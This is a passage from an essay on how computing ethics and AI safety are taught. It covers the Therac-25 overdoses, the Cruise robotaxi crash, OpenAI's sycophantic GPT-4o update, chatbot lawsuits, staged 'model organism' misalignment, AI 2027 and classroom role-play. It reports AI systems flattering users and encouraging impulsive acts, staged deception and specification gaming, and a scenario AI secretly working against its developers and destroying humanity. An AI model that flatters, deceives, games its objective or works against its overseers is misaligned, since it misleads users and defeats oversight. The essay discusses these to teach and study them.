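An ethics class can spend most of its time on who told whom about the danger. Tim Still, the Marietta physicist, asked AECL about a possible overdose in June 1985, but the other clinics didn't learn of the incident until after later accidents. American law then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries. In November 1985 Canadian regulators asked AECL to make the machine shut down fully after a dose fault, so that operators couldn't carry on by pressing one key. AECL instead cut the number of times they could press it from five to three. Each of these events involved a decision, and the duty in the ACM's code of ethics to report signs of danger applies to most of them.

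A safety class would start from the machine's design. Wilfrid Laurier University's course page *The Therac-25 Incidents* lists overconfidence in software and the confusion of reliability with safety among its lessons. The Therac-25 was fairly reliable, in that it treated hundreds of patients without injuring them, but it was unsafe because one software error could kill someone. The Therac-20 had the same editing fault but hurt nobody, because separate circuits would not let the beam turn on. At the University of Chicago, its fuses and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began practicing on it and made unusual typing mistakes.

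The case also suits the session of Harvard's CS 2881R on "defense in depth", the use of several independent safeguards so that the failure of one isn't fatal. The session's schedule takes its software history from security, with classic attacks on databases and computer memory. In *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective available through a University of Waterloo software course, Leveson observes that software often controls whatever hardware backups remain.

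### A robotaxi in a planning course

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. Michael Pope, a philosopher in Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program, led a discussion of the crash in a course on planning and learning methods in AI. He told the Harvard Gazette that his team had framed it as a cautionary tale and as a design challenge for cases "where collisions are unavoidable". Students considered how to train and design systems for such unpredictable situations.

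The real taxi accident is a much better teaching case than the usual self-driving dilemma, because the taxi's software didn't detect that anybody was underneath it. *Introducing Ethical Thinking About Autonomous Vehicles Into an AI Course*, which describes an older one-week module, uses the trolley problem, where the decision-maker knows who is on each track.

But "unavoidable" needs a closer look. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in two reports that Cruise commissioned. The combined timeline, in seconds before impact, is roughly as follows.

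- **7.9 to 5.3:** The woman crosses the taxi's lane, against the signal, while the taxi speeds up from 5.5 to 13.5 mph. Its software predicts that she will be clear in time.
- **4.8:** The predicted paths of the woman and the other car could meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them.
- **2.9:** The other car hits her.
- **0.78:** She enters the taxi's lane. Immediate braking would have avoided contact.
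- **0.25:** The taxi's software sends the command to brake.

The Cruise taxi struck the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. According to Cruise's technical report, a human driver couldn't have reacted in time, but an automated system could have. Whether the collision was avoidable therefore depends on which driver students use as the standard. Asking which standard to use would be a better discussion question than one that assumes the collision was or wasn't avoidable.

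The dragging was avoidable. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, and about a twentieth of a second after stopping, the taxi began to pull over, a maneuver meant to make it safer. Remote staff connected within five seconds, but the taxi was already moving. Koopman thinks it should have waited for them. He suggests that Cruise's engineers may have favored a quick exit because stalled robotaxis had been blocking traffic and drawing bad publicity. A planning class can discuss when a car should wait, since one that always waits after a bump will sometimes block an ambulance.

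The next morning Cruise held a video call with the federal road safety agency, and the part of the video that showed the dragging did not play. Nobody on the call described it, and the company's written report also left it out. Koopman counts more than 100 people at Cruise who knew by then. California suspended the company's permits on October 24. Cruise later accepted a criminal fine of $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, 2024). A University of San Francisco case study of the crash (2024) focuses on public worries about accountability. A student could easily study the crash as a planning problem in one department and as a question of honesty in another without connecting the two.

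Even factual accounts of an accident deserve some suspicion. Smith (2024) points out that Cruise's main report came from a law firm whose clients included both Cruise and General Motors. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover General Motors'.

### The chatbot update that OpenAI withdrew

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

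OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

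Before the launch, the model did well on the standard tests of its behavior, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users over the testers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged it.

Instructors can teach the case as a failure of process. The people whose job was to notice problems did notice one, but no rule required managers to give their judgment any weight when the metrics were good. OpenAI's remedies mostly fit this reading. It promised to treat a model's behavior as a possible reason to block a launch and to give hands-on testing more influence. Willison (2025), a programmer who had found the company's first explanation thin, compared its second explanation to a good postmortem of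 a service outage.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reads more like an account of training that worked but had a badly set objective. OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback, which pushed the model toward "overly supportive but disingenuous" answers. The danger was already known, since Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* cites an earlier Anthropic study of how models trained on human preferences can learn to favor agreeable answers.

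Changes that are harmless on their own can do harm together, as this invented example shows. Suppose a user describes a reckless business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, and a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and user ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.74 to 0.66. Now suppose engineers add a second signal that scores the two replies as users do, also with a weight of 0.2, and the main signal's weight drops to 0.6. The flattering reply then wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested either addition alone would have approved it, because the honest reply would still have won.

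Both readings apply to the trial with users. OpenAI judged the trial partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well, so the trial was weak evidence of the model's quality. Students who see this will want better tests as well as a better training objective. The case is also useful because it fits in one class, though both accounts come from the company that made the mistake.

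### Lawsuits over chatbots and users' deaths

Several families have sued OpenAI over deaths that they connect to ChatGPT. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) reports that a Canadian mother sued in the United States in June 2026, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged her daughter's suicide. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that her claim concerns the chatbot's design. On October 16 Tech Justice Law, which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more suits, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by parents who allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine keeping their daughter alive.

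These are allegations from complaints, which present one side's account in order to win a case, so teachers should not treat them as established examples of what chatbots do. They can still support a careful class on causation, in which students discuss what evidence would show that a product contributed to a death and what a company should do before that evidence exists. The medication suit is probably the best choice, because students can discuss a dosing schedule without reading a stranger's last conversations. Students should know the topic in advance and be able to skip it.

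Lawsuits can also reveal facts that companies would not publish. Leveson and Turner relied partly on sworn testimony from the Therac-25 suits. But one suit was settled before the lawyers could question the programmer, and Leveson and Turner never learned anything about his background.

### Failures made in the laboratory

Safety courses often use failures that researchers have produced on purpose. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of MAIA, a student group at MIT, includes evidence for misalignment and *specification gaming*, in which a system satisfies the literal wording of its goal but not the intent. According to Chooi and colleagues, applicants to CS 2881R had to replicate misalignment from a paper on "model organisms". Safety researchers train small models to misbehave so they can study the misbehavior, much as biologists breed fruit flies with a known defect.

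In a staged failure, nobody gets hurt, students can change one thing at a time, and they don't depend on a company's lawyers for the facts. Hager also staged a failure when he reproduced the Therac-25 fault in Tyler, and AECL did not accept that the fault existed until he could produce it at will.

People who stage a failure set out to find it, so the rate at which it occurs doesn't carry over to ordinary use. This applies to lying caused by impossible tasks or conflicting objectives, which the CS 2881R session on deception planned to "demonstrate", and to rule-breaking on deliberately awkward requests. Staged failures also leave out the organization. A model organism doesn't include a therapist who sees 40 dose faults on a bad day and has stopped worrying about them, or a paralegal who files a safety report with little supervision, as happened at Cruise.

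The Class3 fault would let a class do both. A teacher could write a short program with the same counter and have each of 30 students press "set" 50 times at random moments. Each press has a 1 in 256 chance of landing on zero, so a student has about an 82 percent chance of finding nothing. About five of the 30 would see a failure, and the other 25 would have honest test results suggesting that the machine was safe. The class could then read AECL's letter to Yakima.

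### Hindsight, villains and missing precedents

When students know how a case ends, the warning signs look obvious, so it helps to hand out the story in pieces. A class that has only Still's question from June 1985 and has to write AECL's reply will usually find the decision harder than a class that has seen the whole table.

The GPT-4o case needs the same care, because a rule to stop whenever a tester was uneasy could have blocked good updates too. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model in about a year, and its account does not give the number of others that also felt slightly off to someone. If testers had doubts about all of them, the rule would have blocked every one. Most students will say they would have listened to the testers. They should also say what they would have done about the doubts, such as delaying a week to test for flattery, and what the drawbacks of the delay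 would have been.

The opposite mistake is to treat a failure as something no reasonable person could have foreseen. Cruise employees called the situation their car had faced an "insane hypothetical", and the chief executive described the crash as an extremely rare edge case. Koopman replies that developers' sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering.

Teaching cases also tend to single out a culprit. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents (Abstract)*, a teaching summary by Philip Sarin, attributes the overdoses primarily to software errors and the manufacturer's poor practices. That is defensible in a paragraph, but Leveson and Turner warned that blaming a software error and stopping there can be "misleading and dangerous", because there will always be another bug. The second Yakima overdose came nine months after AECL had found the fault behind the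 Tyler overdoses. Cruise's managers could readily blame the driver who hit the woman first and fled. He deserved blame, but blaming him does nothing to improve the taxi. Teachers can counter this tendency by having each student argue for a different cause and name the change that would have removed it.

The most serious limit of teaching from accidents is that the largest risks have no precedent. There is no real case of an AI system that people could not stop, so some teachers use fiction instead. A skeptic may take the lack of cases as a sign that the worry is speculative. A worried researcher will answer that the worst accidents would leave nobody alive to record them, which is true but doesn't make such accidents likely.

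In each of these cases, somebody could eventually switch the system off. Regulators took about 20 months after the first Therac-25 overdose to have clinics told to stop routine use, California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits, and OpenAI took about five days to withdraw its update. Students can learn a great deal from why the Therac-25 response took so long, including denial, poor reporting and the lack of a safe replacement setting. But loss of control is the possibility that switching a system off stops working, and these accidents contain only hints of it, such as the Therac-25 displaying a low dose while delivering a lethal one.

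Near misses may be the closest thing available to accident cases. One is OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, a case without victims that a class can study. Leveson and Turner describe a US Air Force rule requiring contractors who build space systems to record every safety-related failure in testing, with its correction, and to keep the record up to date for as long as the system is in use. A few such records from AI companies would give teachers better cases than most they have now.

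## Science fiction and future scenarios in class

A teacher who wants a class to think about an AI system that people cannot switch off has to invent an example or borrow one. Ethics and safety teachers both use imagined futures, but for different purposes. Ethics students read or write science fiction to practice noticing a moral problem before anyone has pointed it out. Safety students more often read a *scenario*, an account with specific dates of how the next few years might go, and argue about whether events could happen that way.

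### Stories in place of case studies

In *How to Teach Computer Ethics with Science Fiction*, Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei explain why they built a whole course around stories. They object that in a case study, somebody has already picked out the problem. A student who opens a case about a radiation machine knows to look for a safety failure. At work, the problem turns up in the middle of a project, when she is thinking about something else. They imagine a student who gets full marks on the ethics exam and then acts against her own values in her first job, perhaps without noticing.

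Characters in a story usually have other plans when a problem arises, which is closer to how students will experience such problems themselves. An invented setting also lets students discuss war or surveillance without first defending their existing political positions.

The course regularly includes Ken Liu's story "Here-and-Now", in which Aaron uses an app that lets anyone anonymously offer money for information. He enjoys collecting the payments until someone posts a request about a license plate he recognizes. By the end, his mother is using the app he taught her to use to find things out about him and his father. Students consider whether it matters that the requests are anonymous, who can see them, and why the company calls the payment a "bounty" and not a fee.

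The instructor's guide advises spending 20 to 30 minutes on Aaron before discussing the app in general, because students tend to jump straight to the app. Starting with Aaron is useful because, in Liu's story, the person who learns a secret can suffer as much as the person it is about. The usual definitions of privacy, including differential privacy, do not cover that harm.

### Writing an episode of *Black Mirror*

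Casey Fiesler, who started the list of tech ethics syllabi, has students write the fiction themselves. Her "Black Mirror Writers Room" is named after a television series in which slightly more advanced versions of current technology usually lead to bad outcomes. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) describes the exercise, which Fiesler had published in 2018.

Small groups choose an issue, such as social media privacy or biased algorithms. They work out how the technology might develop, what harm could follow, and whose story would best convey the warning. Each group writes a short blurb on a slide that looks like a Netflix page and presents it to the class. Finally, students discuss a "Light Mirror" version, or what people could do now to prevent that future.

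Klassen and Fiesler interviewed 12 university instructors who had run this exercise or one like it. In one group's episode, a medical app that has replaced doctors fails to recognize a pandemic. In another, an autistic man who avoids eye contact cannot get past an AI job interview, so no company will hire him. Instructors said that students had fun and pulled together ideas from across the term. One who taught machine learning liked the exercise because he was reluctant to lecture about ethics.

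The interviews also turned up a weakness. Morgan Ames, who taught at Berkeley, warned that people who speculate draw on their own experience and end up imagining a middle-class white user. The episodes the instructors described fit her warning, since several were about class or gender but none was about race. Neil Ernst of the University of Victoria worried about students who already live with what their classmates are making up, such as secret police with facial recognition. The "Light Mirror" discussion solves neither problem. A teacher could do more by asking each group to write about a person unlike its members, using something that person has said or written as a source.

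### Six universities and one textbook

Burton, Goldsmith and Mattei later wrote a textbook with two others, *Computing and Technology Ethics*, which includes 12 science fiction stories. In *Experience Report* (Burton, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2026), six instructors describe how they used it.

| University | Course | What students did | How they responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Chicago | Required; 30 per section | Analyzed a story with each ethical theory; took turns leading discussion | About 75% reported more empathy; a few found it "too much like an English class" |
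| Kentucky | Elective, recently grown from 45 students to 115 | Read stories closely in groups; debated current issues for the final | Liked the stories; many skipped the rest of the book |
| Tulane | Elective for all majors; 150 students | Spent two weeks on "Here-and-Now" and the traps of designing technology | Rated the course materials 4.6 out of 5 |
| Michigan-Flint | Required; 35 students, on Zoom | Read a story together each week; wrote a code of ethics for a new technology | Some stories had graphic scenes, which the class skipped when needed |
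| Carleton | Elective; over 60 students | Argued in the roles of people with a stake in the story; held 30-minute debates | Rated the course 4.73 out of 5 |
| Simmons | First-year writing, paired with programming | Each team argued from one ethical theory all term | Loved the discussions; wanted a system that settles right and wrong |

The courses share a book, but their teaching methods differ. At Michigan-Flint, students had to restate a classmate's position to that person's satisfaction before criticizing it. At Simmons, teams regularly split up so that each discussion group had someone speaking for each theory. Students mostly praised the discussions, and it's hard to say how much of that depended on fiction.

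Reading load was the most common complaint. Many students in Chicago are not native English speakers, and Burton found that 8 to 12 well-chosen pages per class worked better than whole chapters. Kentucky's library bought a license so that students could read the textbook for free, but many still read only the stories. Reading in class, as at Michigan-Flint, avoids this problem but takes up half the week's meetings.

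A Kentucky student did not understand what many of the readings had to do with computer science. The complaint is fair, because a class can spend an hour on a character's motives without mentioning a system that anybody has to build. Some stories stay closer to computing than others. Liu trained as a computer scientist and based his app on one in a research paper, and the study question about who can see the requests concerns access control. Teachers can also follow Alan Tsang, whose privacy unit at Carleton includes differential privacy and contextual integrity. Simmons students examined local technology companies where many of them hoped to work.

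Safety teachers have a similar worry. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak writes that he constantly fears students learn less when class gets too philosophical and they don't get enough hands-on experience.

### AI 2027 as a set text

The scenario courses use most often is probably *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves to superhuman ability within a few years, while the United States and China race each other.

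Barak assigned it for the first class of Harvard's safety course in September 2025, alongside *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity or the internet and argue that society will adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, however fast laboratories develop it.

Chooi and colleagues report in their notes that Harvard students asked why the *AI 2027* scenario was so full of specific, subjective details. The note-takers answer that it is one path somebody might reach by repeatedly asking what would plausibly happen next, and not necessarily the most likely one. Students also objected that new technology takes years to spread. Atticus Wang, one of the note-takers, replied that the disaster in the scenario requires only competition and the use of AI inside the laboratories, so slow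 adoption by everyone else would not prevent it. Kokotajlo was asked why limits on chip exports were not his top priority. He answered that he thought the United States would waste even a two-year lead by letting China steal the technology and by speeding ahead when it could have been careful.

Students in David Evans's class at the University of Virginia discussed the same two texts in January 2026, and Hossain, Chen and colleagues wrote up the discussion in *Class 4*. Most of the class found Narayanan and Kapoor more realistic, but much of the argument was about the writers. Skeptics said that nobody on the *AI 2027* team had experience in geopolitics, and that the team's preferred policies would benefit large AI companies. A defender pointed out that Kokotajlo had given up millions of dollars to keep the right to speak about AI safety. Motives are worth discussing, but a class can spend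 an hour on them without examining any step of the forecast.

The Virginia students also reasoned that there were no full AI agents of the predicted kind yet, but that evidence was soon out of date. The Harvard class had read a study by METR, an organization that tests AI models, which estimated the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length was about 50 minutes for a leading model in early 2025 and had been doubling every seven months. At that pace it would have reached about six hours by November 2026. That month METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Students who doubted in 2025 that progress would continue at that pace would now see that it was faster. This supports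 only the scenario's premise about speed, since a model that can do longer tasks need not have goals of its own.

### One scene, taught both ways

The turning point of *AI 2027* shows how the two methods differ. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, relies on a system called Agent-4 for most of its research. Staff find inconclusive signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and a Chinese rival is close behind. A committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. The scenario has two endings. In one, the committee presses on, and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, the committee slows down, and people survive, though a small group holds enormous power.

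An ethics teacher could treat this scene like "Here-and-Now". Students could discuss who noticed the signs first, what that person was supposed to be doing at the time, and what a junior researcher would risk by raising the alarm. The word "race" probably affects the committee much as "bounty" affects Aaron, so students could rewrite the meeting without that word. They could also retell the month from the position of one of the company's Chinese researchers, a group that AI companies dismiss in the scenario.

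A safety teacher would ask what has to be true for the meeting to take place, and what we should already be able to see if events are following the account. They would also ask whether a better test could have made the evidence conclusive, how long that test would have taken, and whether slowing down would help if the rival carried on.

The ethics questions are worth asking even if the forecast is nonsense. A student who puts the chance of an Agent-4 at one in a thousand can still learn something about meetings where the evidence is unclear and stopping would mean giving up a lot. The safety questions matter only if the events have some real chance of happening, so a safety teacher has to address how likely they are.

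### Vivid stories and weak probabilities

Detail makes a story more convincing but less likely to come true exactly. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a break in relations, and they gave a higher figure. But the two events together can't be more likely than the break alone, because a break with an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen.

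Students can check a scenario by splitting it into steps and multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one student gives a 50 percent chance that AI does most AI research by about 2027. If that happens, she gives a 50 percent chance that a system ends up with goals its makers did not intend, then a 60 percent chance that they see only ambiguous signs of it, and then a 50 percent chance that they carry on. The whole scenario then has a 7.5 percent chance. A classmate who gives every step 80 percent gets 41 percent, though neither student's estimate for any single step sounds unreasonable.

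The first student's overall estimate of disaster may be higher than 7.5 percent. If she thinks the same events could easily happen a few years later and raises the first step to 90 percent, the total becomes 13.5 percent. There are also other routes to disaster, such as misuse. A scenario can therefore be too specific to believe and still point to a risk worth worrying about, which is more or less how the Harvard notes defend *AI 2027*.

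The harder worry is anchoring, since a student who starts with one vivid future may judge all others by how much they differ from it. Teachers mostly respond by assigning competing scenarios. *The Political Economy of AI*, Henry Farrell's draft syllabus for international policy students, starts with a week of "Different Stories about the AI Transition", including both texts and a paper that treats large AI models as cultural and social technologies. The appendix to Barak's *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* has forecasts compiled by OpenAI's o3 model, including one in which AI stagnates and the economy grows at about 2 percent a year. Harvard's published schedule lists an interactive simulator of an AI takeoff later in the term, along with papers on both sides of the argument. A simulator is probably the best remedy because it lets students change the assumptions and see which ones matter.

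### Playing the scenario

In a *tabletop exercise*, players act as decision-makers and a facilitator decides what happens. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game about AI that they had tested at more than 30 events. Each turn covers a year or two. Players negotiate, choose public and secret actions, and hear how the world has changed. They should mostly act realistically, but about one action in ten should be one they think their character has only a 10 percent chance of taking. Afterward, the facilitator reveals the secrets, and players say which developments surprised them and which rulings they dispute.

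In *Intelligence Rising*, which developed from an earlier game, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, seven of them in university courses and six with student groups. Teams playing companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. Good endings almost always required rivals to cooperate, but they often deceived each other even after agreeing to cooperate. Running the games left the facilitators more worried about a military conflict over AI.

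These lessons are plausible, but they come from a fairly insular group. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the study. In at least 39 of the 43 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The game's technology tree also leads to radically transformative AI, so players compete for something that may not be attainable in reality. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. Their findings are good evidence of how such people behave under the game's rules, but not of how likely a real race is.

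For an ethics teacher, the game's larger fault is that everyone plays somebody powerful. Avin and colleagues admit this and suggest adding marginalized people. Tsang's role-plays at Carleton offer a simple model for this. A fifth team could represent workers whose jobs the companies are automating, with little money but the power to strike, vote or sue. The other teams would have to deal with people who are excluded from the negotiations but can still disrupt them.

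### "Are We Doomed?"

At the University of Chicago, the astrophysicist Daniel Holz and the sociologist James Evans assigned both fiction and forecasts in their course Are We Doomed?, which Rivka Galchen described in *The New Yorker* in 2024. Several dozen undergraduate and graduate students met for about three hours a week to question a guest expert on nuclear war, climate change, biological threats, misinformation or AI. The assigned materials included a report by the UN's climate panel and chapters of *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk. They also included *Dr. Strangelove*, Pixar's *Wall-E*, a graphic history of germ warfare, and Ursula K. Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed*.

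Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of machine learning, told the class by video that he had timed his life well, since he would die before the end. When a student asked about safeguards, he answered, "My advice is to be seventy-six." The students laughed, but the advice is no use to 20-year-olds.

This teaching can frighten students. *AI 2027* left many of the Virginia students with "fear and dread", and some felt powerless, even though most of them doubted the forecast. A little fear is a reasonable response to a frightening subject, but students also need something to do. The Virginia students took some comfort from seeing communities resist data centers. MIT's *Safeguarding the Future* (2025), which covers a similar range of catastrophes, set aside three classes for project work and a fourth for final presentations. Fiesler's "Light Mirror" also gives students something to do, and it takes only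 a few minutes.

The instructor at Michigan-Flint found that frightening scenes in some of the textbook's stories could distress students who had lived through abuse or confinement, and wanted a notice before each of those stories. Skipping a scene in class helped, but a story about an assault makes little sense if the assault is left out.

### What anyone has measured

The evidence for science fiction in ethics courses consists mainly of teachers' accounts and student ratings. Three of the six instructors in the 2026 report co-wrote the textbook. At Illinois Chicago, the 75 percent of students who reported more empathy did so in course evaluations or in final reflections for the teacher who had chosen the stories. Tulane's rating covers a whole course in which the textbook took up two weeks. The main argument for using stories is that they make students better at noticing problems that nobody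 has pointed out, but none of the six instructors tested this.

Role-play has somewhat firmer support, but as a way to anticipate how opponents will react. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which people tried to predict how real conflicts had turned out. Experts and novices did badly when they imagined themselves in the other side's position, while groups who acted out the roles together came much closer. This research doesn't show that students learn more from role-play, or that it works for technology that doesn't exist yet.

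There is even less evidence about how scenarios affect students' beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi tested only headlines, and a long, well-told scenario may change beliefs more. In his course on AI futures for public administration students at Columbia, Daniel Björkegren pairs speculation with data and historical cases such as electrification. He reports in *The institutions AI will need* that about half of his first class were skeptics about AI, while nearly all of his second class believed it would transform society. The change may have had little to do with his teaching, since AI improved a good deal between the two classes.

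Teachers could test both methods with simple experiments. To test fiction, they could give students an ordinary design document with an ethical problem buried in the technical detail, ask only for comments, and count how many students mention the problem before and after a term of reading stories. To test scenarios, they could use the many classes that already assign *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* together. Most students in Evans's class had to read only one and could choose which, so any difference in their views might reflect that choice rather than the reading. If teachers randomly assigned which text each student read first, and every student estimated the chance of catastrophe after each one, the class could see how strongly the first text had anchored them.

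## Who does the teaching

The people who teach ethics and safety to computing students are mainly philosophers, science and technology studies scholars, and machine learning researchers, and each group tends to leave out what the others know best. To find out how *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* affect students, a teacher has to lead a good discussion of both, and hardly anyone trains for that. Hiring matters too, because a university that doesn't count a class toward someone's teaching duties depends on that person volunteering to teach it.

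### Philosophers

A philosopher can show a class that two people who both want a "fair" system may want different things, and can then test each view against cases. Basl, Creel and colleagues (2025), in *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics*, argue that computing needs this skill more than many professions do. Doctors, lawyers and aviation engineers have established norms and policies for handling ethical problems, but most areas of computing have no equivalent, so graduates will face questions that no rule settles. Many of the computer scientists the team has met would like a procedure for choosing a fairness metric, but understand why nobody has supplied one.

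This is close to what Moor wrote about policy vacuums in 1985, and it is a good reason to involve a philosopher in the teaching, though a weaker one for leaving it to philosophers alone. The student in Harvard's programming course who wondered what to tell a manager needed to know who in a company can stop a launch, and a philosophy degree doesn't cover that. Philosophers also have to learn enough computer science to fit a module to a course, which Basl and colleagues admit is hard work.

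All seven co-authors belong to the module programs at Northeastern or Harvard and are trying to recruit other philosophers, so they write more about the benefits than the drawbacks, but they are specific about jobs. Harvard's program began with four modules that one graduate student designed, and it now typically runs modules in 24 courses a year. It has recently employed as many as four full-time philosophy postdocs, who also do research in tech ethics, and a permanent program director who is a lecturer in philosophy. Postdoc contracts usually last only a few years, so the program probably loses many postdocs soon after they learn what a course on computer vision needs.

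Northeastern's pilot used postdocs too. After it succeeded, the computer science and philosophy departments jointly hired two permanent teaching faculty. Their work designing and delivering modules counts in place of a standard course. More recently, the philosophy department and the college of engineering jointly hired another philosopher.

Counting modules toward a philosopher's teaching load may matter more than the number of posts. A philosopher who visits ten courses in a year does a lot of preparation, but each visit is only one class in somebody else's course. Unless the university counts the visits, she makes them on top of a full teaching load and has good reason to stop when she gets busy. Counting them also shows what the university gives up, since she then teaches one fewer course elsewhere.

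Her department may benefit in return. Northeastern's combined major in computer science and philosophy has more than 200 students. Basl and colleagues say that the relationship behind the modules brought the money to hire faculty and build the major, though they don't claim that the modules attracted the students.

### STS scholars

An STS scholar brings evidence about how a technology came to exist and who paid for it, as in the Washington students' readings on switchboard operators and cashierless shops. Such a scholar's course is most likely to leave out how to build or measure anything. Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) report in *You Can’t Sit With Us* that some humanities and social science courses teach that quantitative fixes are inadequate because they leave out too much of the situation. The readings also often assume that students know the theory. A computing student could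 leave such a course able to critique a hiring algorithm well without knowing how to audit one.

Universities seldom teach these courses in an STS department. Raji and colleagues sorted 254 AI ethics courses at 132 universities by where they were taught. The table combines some of their smaller categories.

| Department | Courses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83 | 33% |
| Engineering and mathematics | 28 | 11% |
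| Information or library science | 54 | 21% |
| Philosophy | 31 | 12% |
| Communications and media studies | 28 | 11% |
| Law and business | 15 | 6% |
| STS | 5 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary and other | 10 | 4% |

Many people with STS interests probably work in information and communications departments. There they can teach a whole course as part of their ordinary teaching, but computing students have to seek it out. Washington avoids this problem by offering CSE 480 within computer science, though the course carries only two credits and no letter grade. Nobody seems to have described a joint post for an STS scholar like the ones Northeastern created for philosophers.

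### The charge of exclusion

Raji, who also gave a guest lecture in Stanford's safety course, thinks the problem is more basic than who gets hired. She and her co-authors argue that computing degrees have long rewarded programming and mathematics and treated everything social as soft. When scandals made ethics urgent, departments added it in a form that suited their own methods, without engaging seriously with other disciplines. They call this "exclusionary pedagogy".

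In their view, it also flatters students. A computer scientist with a little ethics training comes to see herself as an "ethical unicorn" who can do the technical and the social work alone. But engineers are often absent when salespeople or executives make the decision that causes harm. After the Quebec Bridge collapsed in 1907, a royal commission blamed the engineer Theodore Cooper, but a later study of the organizations involved found that he and other engineers had been working under confused contracts. The argument is that improving one engineer's character does little to prevent a failure like that.

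Only five of the courses on Fiesler's crowd-sourced list allowed teaching across disciplines or had prerequisites light enough for students from various majors to enroll. Just one mentioned that disciplines differ in method, and none planned to discuss the limits of its own approach. At Berkeley, the law school, the information school, and the computer science and history departments each ran a separate course. Courses in the humanities and social sciences commonly assigned Safiya Noble and Virginia Eubanks, while computing courses commonly assigned textbooks by computer scientists.

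There are reasons to discount these findings somewhat. Raji and colleagues could read full syllabi for only 84 of the 254 courses, because 167 were not freely available online and three were not in English. If all five open courses were among the 84, their share would be 6 percent rather than 2, which is still low. A syllabus also rarely shows what happens when a student from another department objects in class. The reading lists are less neatly divided by discipline than Raji and colleagues suggest. One of the books classed as computer science is *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, who has a doctorate in philosophy.

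The table also complicates the charge, because more than half of the courses were outside computer science, engineering and mathematics. Other disciplines were teaching AI ethics, but separately. Raji and colleagues say that the neglect is mutual, but they concentrate on computer science because its graduates have the most power over the systems.

Raji and colleagues dismiss "quick ethics fixes", including modules that computer scientists develop for themselves. The module programs at Harvard and Northeastern are the best answer to this criticism, because philosophers help design the modules and usually teach them. One Northeastern module connects philosophical accounts of fairness to the technical trade-offs between fairness metrics. A list of whole courses leaves out this kind of teaching.

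The reply is only partial, since having a philosopher visit doesn't bring in the social scientist or the affected person whom Raji and colleagues also want in class. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Raji and colleagues' paper recommends that students practice judging which discipline a problem needs. Engineers who can do that know when to call someone else, and they can't learn it without some ethics teaching. The paper also offers thin support for its claim that such teaching makes no noticeable difference to graduates' work, citing a 1991 article on moral education.

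### Machine learning researchers

Machine learning researchers usually run safety courses. They know how current systems work and can tell students which published results are likely to hold up, but they usually know less about law, history and professional codes. The department doesn't need to hire anyone, because it already employs them to do research. At Harvard, Barak's CS 2881R ran under an existing course title, "Topics in Foundations of ML", so nobody needed to create a post.

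Barak divides his time between his Harvard professorship and OpenAI, where he works on alignment and safety. A note on Harvard's course website addresses the potential conflict of interest and invites students with concerns to contact him, the other staff or the school's administration. According to the note, he would count it a great success if graduates worked on AI safety anywhere, including for OpenAI's competitors.

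The guest list shows how far he looked beyond his employer. The fall 2025 schedule had ten guests:

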